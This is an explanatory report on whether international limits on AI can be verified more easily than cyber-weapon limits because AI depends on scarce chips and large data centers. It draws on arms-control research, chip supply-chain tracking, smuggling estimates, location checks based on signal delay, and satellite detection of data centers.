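# Whether AI's dependence on chips and data centers makes AI limits easier to verify than cyber limits

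## What verification requires and why code defeats it

Arms control agreements limit what states may build, hold or use. Each side needs evidence of whether the other is complying, and verification is the work of gathering and judging it. Governments have found ways to verify limits on battleships, missiles and nuclear material. They have discussed limiting cyber weapons since the 1990s but have never agreed on a limit that can be verified. Artificial intelligence is software too, so a treaty on AI might run into the same obstacle. Many researchers think the obstacle would be smaller, because the most advanced AI models are made in large data centers that outsiders can see and that need many scarce chips.

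Compute means the chips that run AI, or the amount of calculation they do. Training is the computation that produces a model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a treaty or law bans, licenses or monitors a training run or a facility.

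*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, caps the size of training runs in FLOP, and inspectors check the caps by tracking AI chips and verifying what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise covers only projects that occupy thousands of AI chips for months. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising areas for checking on developers. A cyber limit would instead restrict possessing, developing or using the code and access that let a state break into or damage computer systems.

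### How inspectors check a treaty

*Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) sorts established verification methods into four types. Inspectors can locate and monitor objects, on the ground or by satellite; count them; measure a physical, chemical or biological property and compare it with an agreed value; or track goods through trade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, combines several of these methods. Its staff seal equipment, install cameras, count machines, take samples and read radiation levels.

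Verification needs a physical object to inspect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can validate independently against an objective standard. Measurement can even distinguish weapons that look alike. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but had a measurably different warhead configuration.

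The evidence also has to hold up against a determined cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a state that might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. Even a true declaration may leave something out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA checks that declarations are both correct and complete. Completeness is usually harder to check, since inspectors must rule out the existence of things nobody has shown them.

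Most of these methods fail on code, as Reinhold and Reuter explain. A file has no fixed location, since a cloud service may copy it to another country or split it across several machines. Counting copies is uninformative because anyone can make more. Tracing trade does not help much, since civilian, commercial and military users all buy the same hardware and software. An inspector who searched a computer might still miss a forbidden program, because encryption tools can hide files in what looks like empty disk space. Reinhold and Reuter think that thresholds carry over best, with compliance judged by how much of something a state uses rather than by whether a tool is present.

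### Why there is no cyber treaty

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, give four reasons. The first is that states cannot measure each other's strength. Negotiators can count warheads or pounds of a chemical agent and bargain over the totals, but they cannot count cyber weapons, which the owner can regenerate at any time. A total would be a poor measure of strength anyway, because some cyber weapons work only against one particular system, and only if the attacker already has access to it. The skill of a country's hackers is easier to judge, but a treaty can hardly limit it.

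Uncertainty about military effects is another obstacle. Nuclear technology developed slowly and often in view, so governments had time to adjust their agreements or prepare a response. Methods of intrusion change with little warning, so a treaty could be obsolete almost as soon as the parties sign it. Enforcement is also weak. A state that detects a violation has to work out who was responsible and then convince the other parties, who may not have the skills to check for themselves. That can take a long time, and a proportionate punishment for purely virtual damage is hard to design.

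The remaining obstacle, monitoring, matters most for the comparison with AI. Borghard and Lonergan consider two ways to monitor, the first of which is inspection. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so an inspector would need to search all of a state's government networks to confirm that it has none. No government would allow that, because the inspector would learn where the networks are vulnerable, which is what an attacker wants to know. The inspection might also violate the agreement itself.

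The other way is for a state to monitor the other side without its cooperation, using what diplomats call national technical means. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph the other side's missiles without touching anything on the ground. The cyber equivalent is to break into another government's networks, which is also how a real attack starts. Defenders who find the intruder may be unable to tell a compliance check from ordinary spying or preparation for a strike. They could easily assume the worst and escalate, and the monitoring would then cause the kind of crisis the treaty was supposed to prevent.

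Roguski (2021), in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, adds that inspecting a cyber weapon may make it useless. Such a weapon has a means of delivery, such as an infected email attachment; an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in the target's software; and a payload that does the spying or the damage. The exploit works only while the flaw remains unpatched. An inspector has to read the weapon's code, and a state that knows the code can patch its systems. A missile, by contrast, still works after an inspector has counted it. Roguski cites a White House cybersecurity coordinator who described calls for immediate disclosure of software flaws as "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

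A thorough inspection would therefore expose the host's defenses and also spoil its arsenal. Ford (2010), in *The Trouble with Cyber Arms Control*, compared a ban on cyber weapons to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, whose members have never agreed on a verification protocol because the relevant equipment is so widespread and easy to conceal. He thought a cyber ban would be far harder to verify, since the "weapon" is not even physical.

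### Detection, disclosure and the dead zone

Cyber weapons are an extreme case of a general trade-off in arms control. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but what it reveals may help its rival in an arms race or a war (Coe and Vaynman, cited in Lamberth and Scharre 2023). This trade-off has not stopped all arms control, so it must be milder in some cases than in others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes the difference to two properties of the technology.

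Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military or banned uses from permitted ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by asking whether the military version looks different, whether it is developed differently, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognizable way, and how long it takes to convert a civilian version. When distinguishability is low, the other side can see a violation without recognizing it, so it needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. Distinguishability therefore determines how much monitoring a treaty needs, but not how much harm that monitoring does.

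The harm depends on integration, which is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors who visit a base to check a limit on one type of drone may learn the weak points of other drones that share its parts, and may see whatever else is in the hangar. At a civilian drone factory, they may learn trade secrets and roughly how many military drones the country could build in wartime. A nuclear power program is largely separate from the armed forces and the rest of the economy, so its inspectors learn little about the host country's tanks or ships.

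Crossing the two properties gives four cells:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few obstacles. Example: long-range missiles from 1970, which the superpowers limited in the SALT agreements | Inspections would disclose too much, but states can restrict them or do without. Example: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 |
| **Low distinguishability** | States need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them. Example: nuclear material under the IAEA | The "dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. Example: cyber weapons |

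To test the scheme, Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. Some of these changed over time, so the dataset has 29 cases. Five fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced a real arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. Five cases is a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe did the coding themselves. They also say that technology is only one of several influences on the outcome. Still, the archival evidence fits their account. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, and that inspections could disclose information at "unacceptable risk".

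Cyber weapons are hard to distinguish from legitimate tools, and inspecting for them risks exposing secrets. Attackers and defenders use the same tools, such as Nmap, a free program that scans networks for weaknesses. A bank's security team may need the latest attack software to find flaws in its own systems. Spyware companies sell to both military and commercial customers. Because governments, armies and most industries depend on networks, an inspector could learn something sensitive almost anywhere.

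The diplomatic record is consistent with this difficulty. American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban in 1996, and Russia then repeatedly put resolutions for cyber disarmament before the United Nations, which the United States always opposed. A 2015 agreement between the United States and China covered only industrial espionage. The norms that all UN members accepted in 2021 are nonbinding and include no verification. The closest thing to an exception is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group of 42 states, which added "intrusion software" to its lists in 2013. It covers only exports, so members may still build and use such software.

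A technology can move from one cell to another, which matters for AI. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Other scholars credit better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence reports of the time pointed to visible changes in the rockets and launch sites themselves. Space technology moved in the opposite direction, because spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with one to sabotage it.

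### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, and any differences will be deep in the source code, so a state would need access to the inner workings of a rival's systems to tell them apart. But AI is also spreading through armies and economies as a component of other systems, so even a limited look at the algorithms might reveal secrets about weapons or commercial products. They suggest that states try to regulate behavior, whose effects others can observe, instead of limiting the capability itself.

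That forecast is about military applications of AI. A compute threshold applies at an earlier point, to the physical machines that produce or run the models. But Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix gives reason to doubt that hardware solves the problem. It contains a short table of technologies that they left out of the dataset because these are not weapons in their own right. They code both semiconductors and high-performance computers as low in distinguishability and high in integration, the same scores they give cyber weapons.

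This is the strongest prior case against the compute argument. A chip is much easier to find than a program, but its purpose is no more obvious, and inspectors may be looking at equipment that half the host's economy relies on. The table has less evidence behind it than the main dataset, though. The paper describes it as a quick coding meant to illustrate a point about case selection, and warns that including such technologies would probably overstate the effect of technology on cooperation. States never seriously considered limiting semiconductors or electricity, because they had little to gain, so the absence of a semiconductor treaty is poor evidence that one would be impossible to verify.

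*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the same framework to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. It rates distinguishability as low for training data, very low for algorithms, and low to medium for compute. Compute is hard to distinguish because the same chips can simulate the climate or a military campaign. Hickey concludes that controls on compute are a coarse tool because they tend to reduce civilian and military capacity together.

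A coarse limit has an advantage for verification, however. If a threshold applies to every project above a certain size, inspectors need to know only how big a project is, not whether it is civilian or military. The low scores for chips and computers reflect the difficulty of telling who is using the technology and for what, which inspectors would largely not need to know under a treaty on size. But states would have to give up civilian benefits along with military ones, and they may refuse.

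The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defense think tank, makes roughly this objection. It says that applying count-and-cap verification to AI is a category error, since it sees AI as a general-purpose capability that states compete over through their industrial base. This is a good reason to doubt that governments will want a cap, but a weaker reason to think they couldn't check one.

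Others put compute somewhere in the middle. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says compute "sits uneasily between the cases" in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, because a training cluster is physical. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a more hopeful view from the researcher Mauricio Baker, who studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification. Baker thinks checking AI might become no harder than nuclear problems states have already handled, if they focus on hardware and prepare the technical methods and institutions in advance.

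### The case that states could verify cyber limits

A minority of researchers think that cyber limits can be verified, at least in part. If they are right, the difference between AI and cyber limits is smaller. The most concrete proposal comes from Reinhold and Reuter. They start from the fact that people designed cyberspace and can redesign it, which is not true of the sea or the air. They list what an outsider can measure without altering the host's systems: a facility's power supply and consumption, its cooling, its network bandwidth, its connections to other networks and the number of staff who maintain it. Sudden growth in these figures could reveal a new cyber unit. The security company Mandiant used the expansion of network capacity as one piece of evidence when it tied a series of intrusions to a unit of the Chinese army.

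For a closer view, inspectors could log traffic metadata (who connected to whom, when, and how much data passed) and look for the use of anonymity services and known exploits. The best argument for these measures is that they need little new technology. Data centers already record most of this data for safety and security, so a treaty would mainly have to make the logs tamper-proof and give the other side access.

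These figures can miss cyber weapons, because a small team can write a dangerous exploit on ordinary computers in a building whose electricity use does not stand out. Reinhold and Reuter concede that some of their parameters are only generic values, and that monitoring cannot directly detect exploits for flaws that nobody else has discovered. The best physical case for cyber verification rests on power, cooling and facility size, which advocates of AI verification also want to measure. These measurements track what a treaty would limit less closely for cyber weapons than for AI.

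Cryptography offers an answer to Roguski's point that inspection ruins the weapon. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built a system that lets someone prove they know a flaw in a program without revealing the flaw or the input that triggers it. They demonstrated it on real flaws, including Heartbleed, a notorious leak in the encryption software OpenSSL. *ExTRUST* (2023) describes a system that lets states that do not trust each other find the exploits that appear in more than one of their stockpiles, so that they could retire those and keep the rest secret. Both systems show that a state can prove something about a secret weapon without revealing it. Neither shows that a state has entered all of its weapons, so they help verify that a declaration is correct but not that it is complete.

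An agreement could also limit the use of cyber weapons and ignore possession. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* favors rules on behavior and outcomes, and notes proposals for an independent consortium of experts to work out who carried out an attack. This approach avoids searching government networks. The parties need to establish responsibility after an attack, and they can take their time because one cyberattack is unlikely to do the irreparable damage of a nuclear strike. This may be the most realistic kind of agreement for cyber weapons. It would not suit a treaty such as the draft on superintelligence, which is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, because the evidence would arrive only after the harm.

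### What a physical base would have to change

Missile limits became easy to verify once banned and permitted missiles looked different from the outside. AI would need a similar difference, most obviously in size. A forbidden training run would have to require far more chips and power than any ordinary civilian project, and the threshold between them would have to stay fixed. But Reinhold and Reuter note in passing that as hardware improves, a fixed limit on a facility's electricity allows far more computing within a few years. A threshold also works only while the amount of compute remains a fair guide to what the resulting model can do.

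The size of data centers would make them detectable. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm how much computing a site does, and of what broad kind, without learning the host's model weights, data or military plans. States tolerate IAEA inspections because a nuclear plant has little else in it worth stealing. A data center may serve banks, hospitals and an army from the same building, so inspections would have to be limited to what they need to verify.

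Hardware could help most with completeness. A cyber inspector needs access to every computer in every government office because malware might be on any of them. If large-scale AI work can happen only at a limited number of sites that outsiders can find, inspectors would not need to inspect the rest of the country. This advantage applies to the chips and to work that needs a great many of them at once, but not to trained weights. The weights are an ordinary file, so a treaty limiting who holds them would face the same problems as one on malware.

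## Counting and tracking the chips

A hidden data center needs chips, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. If inspectors could account for those chips from the factory onward, they could work out the most computing power any state might be hiding, even before they looked for the sites. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the best-known statement of this idea, argues that the most capable AI models need a lot of compute, and that outsiders can detect compute, deny it to particular users, measure it and trace it back to a handful of manufacturers. The United Nations brief on frontier AI makes the same case. It adds that the compute needed to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which makes a leading project harder to run on a few unnoticed machines.

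### Compute compared with code, data and exploits

Sastry and colleagues score compute against the other inputs to AI and against the finished model:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectability** | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| **Excludability** | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Quantifiability** | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
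| **Supply chain concentration** | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The scores are expert judgments. No column covers cyber weapons, but the same tests are easy to apply to an exploit.

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large building that draws a lot of power. Data, algorithms and cyber exploits have no such physical footprint.

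Excludability means that the owner can keep other people from using something. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and two users cannot have the same computing capacity at the same moment. No one can keep others from using an algorithm once it is published. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. The owner of a secret exploit can exclude others for a while, but a thief who copies it gets all of it, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there.

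Inspectors can also measure compute. They can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The totals are comparable across countries, whereas negotiators have no such common measure for arsenals of exploits. The parties would still have to agree on which chips to count. Most proposals cover only data center chips designed for AI and leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors. It is unclear how much a cheating party could do with those.

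### Where inspectors could take a count

A lithography machine prints an AI chip's circuit patterns on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, mostly to the designs of American companies such as Nvidia. The processors need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into a finished part. Other companies then build the parts into servers and sell them, often through distributors, to data center operators.

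This concentration is what makes a count feasible, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip most often used for AI.) In the scheme they describe, inspectors track every new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored facility. Any chip factory they cannot track has to stop production. A treaty could collect different evidence at each step:

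| Step | What an inspector would record | What the record could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Serial number and location of each machine | Advanced chips made less efficiently without EUV |
| Processor fabrication | Silicon discs processed, working chips per disc, customer | Customers acting for someone else |
| High-bandwidth memory | Units shipped, and to which packaging plant | Stockpiles from before the treaty |
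| Packaging | Number, type and identity of finished chips | Packaging at undeclared plants |
| Servers and resale | Every change of owner or country | Unreported sales and false paperwork |
| Data centers | Chips on site, matched against a register | Sites that nobody has declared |

Packaging is probably the best place for the main count, because some processors will be found faulty and discarded before that step, and afterwards the chips are shipped to buyers around the world. The parties could also check the packaging count against memory makers' shipments, since each finished chip of a given type contains a fixed amount of memory. A company that wanted to hide output would then need its memory supplier to falsify records too. Exploits can't be cross-checked this way because they have no parts that someone else has to supply.

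Inspectors could count chips accurately and still be wrong about who is buying them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, but not who would end up with them. Production inspectors would therefore need to follow the chips after they leave the factory.

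Current practice is weakest at tracking chips after they are first sold. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, explains that chip designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. A policy researcher told AI Frontiers, in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. As a simple remedy, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed that BIS require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner (CNAS 2025).

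The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows what inspectors could do with such records. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, according to press reports, but when Nvidia cataloged the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare the material a plant has received with what is still there. The shortfall of about 50,000 chips does not prove smuggling, but investigators can use it to decide where to look and how many chips to look for. Bloomberg and The New York Times reported that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, has since mapped the company's ownership and found an opaque network of owners who may have ties to China.

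### How complete the count is

There is no official register of AI chips. The best public substitute is *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI uses company earnings, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate total chip sales and each owner's share. It converts different chip models into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100. A Google TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 units.

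Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. They call these units chips, but the total fits Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents. Of the remainder, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners not named individually in the data, and 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. The ownership data run to the end of 2025. A newer release, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates how much compute the leading developers use, not who owns it.

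The 78% figure is impressive for a group of outsiders with no right to inspect anything. The task has also become easier in one respect, because ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors with access to the manufacturers' records could surely trace more. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding, while nobody can give a comparable limit for a state's hidden exploits.

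A million chips is still a very loose limit. The draft treaty on superintelligence would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so a 1% error in the world total would be enough to hide thousands of violations. The public data are also based on revenue, which companies often record when they deliver to a server assembler, and they leave out unsold inventory. They show who owns a chip, but not where it is or who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their compute. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the world total to specific facilities.

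Inspectors present at the factories from the day a treaty took effect could track almost every chip made afterwards. They would have to trace older chips through sales records and declarations, then search for any that were missing.

### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded these controls on a large scale.

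Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch AI used two methods. The first started from indictments and press investigations alleging that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted. Epoch AI reduced that figure to allow for false allegations and failed shipments, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. The second used the number of sellers in China's gray market and the volume each appeared to handle. The two methods gave median estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

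The two estimates roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses. The most important guess is the share of diverted chips that investigators detect, which Epoch AI sets anywhere from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The low and high ends of the final estimate differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about twice what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. An inspector with a range that wide could not rule out a secret frontier project.

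Chips made in China create a further gap. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese owners, a figure that excludes smuggled chips but combines legal imports with domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend series. Imports of the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, account for about 220,000 of that total. Because China also bought other foreign chips legally, domestic production must account for less than the remaining 900,000 or so. If the allegation about Huawei's front companies is correct, TSMC made some of the Chinese-branded chips in Taiwan.

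A count at TSMC alone would miss the chips made in Chinese factories, and it would miss more as those factories improved. Inspectors would need the same access in China. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not produce frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. A known factory could still understate its output, so inspectors would have to be inside it.

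The smuggling record probably makes a treaty look harder to verify than it would be. Export controls are one country's rules, imposed on buyers whose own government has not accepted them, and selling the smuggled chips is not illegal inside China. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have agreed to declare its chips and admit inspectors. But the smuggling shows that private traders can move hundreds of thousands of chips across borders without a state's open support, and a government that wanted a hidden stockpile could use the same traders.

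### Checking where a chip is

Several proposals would have the chips themselves help with tracking. Satellite navigation is unsuitable because the signals are too weak to penetrate a data center and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading alternative, which measures delay. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with a message that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the answer takes sets a maximum distance:

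maximum distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Singapore. If the chip answers a server there within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 300 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

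The method depends on the chip proving its identity with secret keys. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that these keys are stored on the chip, where someone with physical access might extract them. The smuggler could then leave a cheap device in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. Key extraction would matter more under a treaty than it does for export controls, because the adversary would be a government with as much time and equipment as it needed. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware, which would be harder to copy. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

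In *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026, Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five kinds of tracking method: in-person inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and ways of locating a chip remotely. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and the delay method met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the delay method. The report recommends using the delay method widely and sending inspectors to follow up on the leads it produces.

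CSET judges the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and says the method has significant shortcomings that have not received enough attention. The method would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was more optimistic. It estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

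Even a reliable system would locate only the chips that take part in it. A chip that stops responding may be in China, or it may be broken or switched off. An inspector can investigate a few such chips individually, but investigating tens of thousands would be slow. A chip's location also does not show who is using it. The United Nations brief warns that developers can get around location checks by renting capacity in another country, and current US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent capacity abroad.

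US law does not yet require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In November, Congress was considering adding it to the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The department could choose the delay method or settle for periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a host who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence beforehand.

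The Semiconductor Industry Association has publicly called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet the requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarizes the MIT Technology Review report of his account. Nvidia has not confirmed it, but in December 2025 the company announced a monitoring tool for its customers that could indicate which country a chip is in.

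The act would have limited use as a model for a treaty. It would apply only to chips sent to or within foreign countries, so it would give China no information about chips in the United States. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers. A rival government would have little trust in that arrangement and would want its own servers and inspectors.

### Objections to counting chips

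Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) compares the chip trade with the trade in cyber weapons. It notes that intermediaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore have allegedly helped chips reach China, and that brokers and resellers have similarly helped spyware spread, despite export controls and trade bans. Both markets are profitable enough that many traders will break the rules. If so, physical hardware may give regulators less of an advantage than it seems to.

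Chip traders do resemble spyware brokers, but they sell very different goods. A spyware broker can sell the same program to ten customers, while a chip broker has to obtain another chip for each sale, from a supply chain with few sources, and then ship it. Using commercial trade data, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. That is a tiny part of the total, but it is more than an outsider could learn about most sales of an exploit. The comparison with spyware is most worrying for small quantities, because traders can probably keep moving chips by the hundred whatever the rules are. A hundred thousand chips are much harder to buy, ship and pay for without leaving evidence.

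The National Institute for Public Policy's objection to count-and-cap verification is more basic: AI is not a weapon that inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change in inventory for an inspector to see. They add that chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity are all unsuitable for inspections or ceilings. (An AI model, Claude 4.7, wrote most of this part of the article, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.)

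But arms control has often counted inputs. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material, most of which will never be in a bomb, and the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates ingredients that can be turned into weapons. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also relies on controlling inputs. They want strict export controls on chips (including those already abroad), cloud access, software and talent, and they cite estimates that the West's control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Enforcing the chip controls would require knowing where the chips are. If the United States can track chips well enough to deny them to China, it can probably track them well enough to check a limit, at least outside China.

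The objection does identify a limit to what inspectors can learn from counting chips. A nuclear inspector can measure how enriched uranium is, and low enrichment shows that the material is not ready for a weapon. But a chip that trains a forbidden model is physically the same as one that answers customers' questions. Inspectors can therefore use a chip count to establish the most a state could do, but they would have to monitor the computation to know what it is actually doing.

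Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat while the United States complies. This is as much an argument for verification as against it, but it means each side would need to collect its own evidence at the other's factories and data centers, because it could not rely on the other's declarations or police.

### Whether cyber weapons have a bottleneck

Cyber weapons also require scarce ingredients, but none resembles a chip factory, and nobody needs a machine that only one company in the world can build. The scarcest ingredient has been skill, and Sastry and colleagues rate talent only medium for detectability and low for quantifiability. They also note that civil liberties rightly restrict how far governments can control it. Spyware companies and brokers are a partial bottleneck, since a government can put a particular seller out of business. But the seller's programmers can find another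 employer, and the code already sold continues to work.

AI may be giving cyber weapons a physical bottleneck for the first time. Dodge and Hochberg point out that by April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. If states come to rely on large models to search for flaws, how many they find will depend partly on how many advanced chips they have. Limits on compute would then also slow the production of new exploits. They would not affect the exploits a state already had, which take up almost no space and run on ordinary computers.

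## Finding data centers by their heat, power and size

If inspectors could not account for 50,000 chips on a treaty's register, they would have to find the building that held them. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a site with thousands of them needs a large power supply and a large cooling plant, neither of which a team writing malware needs. Most of this equipment stands outdoors, which makes the building hard to overlook.

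### What an outsider can observe

Evidence of a data center appears long before it opens. The owner has to acquire land, apply for permits, order transformers and chillers, arrange a power supply and hire construction crews. Once running, the data center draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas an office building's demand falls in the evening. It also needs permanent staff, who may tell others about it.

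Epoch AI combines such evidence in a public map of AI data centers. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, its analysts use land use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial images of cooling equipment. From the cooling equipment they can estimate how much heat a site can remove, then how much power its computers use, and then roughly how many chips it holds. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has chips equivalent to 199,000 H100s, running on 237 megawatts (MW).

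Outsiders can do this for Chinese sites too. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the Tennessee site that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest.

Permits and company filings are public only in some countries. Against a secretive rival, a state would depend on its national technical means, above all satellites, which need nobody's consent. Ordinary satellite images show construction, cooling equipment and power lines, while infrared images show whether a site is in use. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published one of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, that was detailed enough to show activity in the cooling systems and substations.

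Other methods need the host's cooperation or someone nearby. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace, and utilities hold the electricity records. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up compressors and fans, even underground, but only at close range, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. Intercepted network traffic adds little, because the chips exchange most of their data over cables inside the building.

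None of these methods can establish what a site is used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and that cooling equipment may be the only thing that sets a data center apart from a factory. The bitcoin site in Rockdale gives off heat just as an AI site would. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock.

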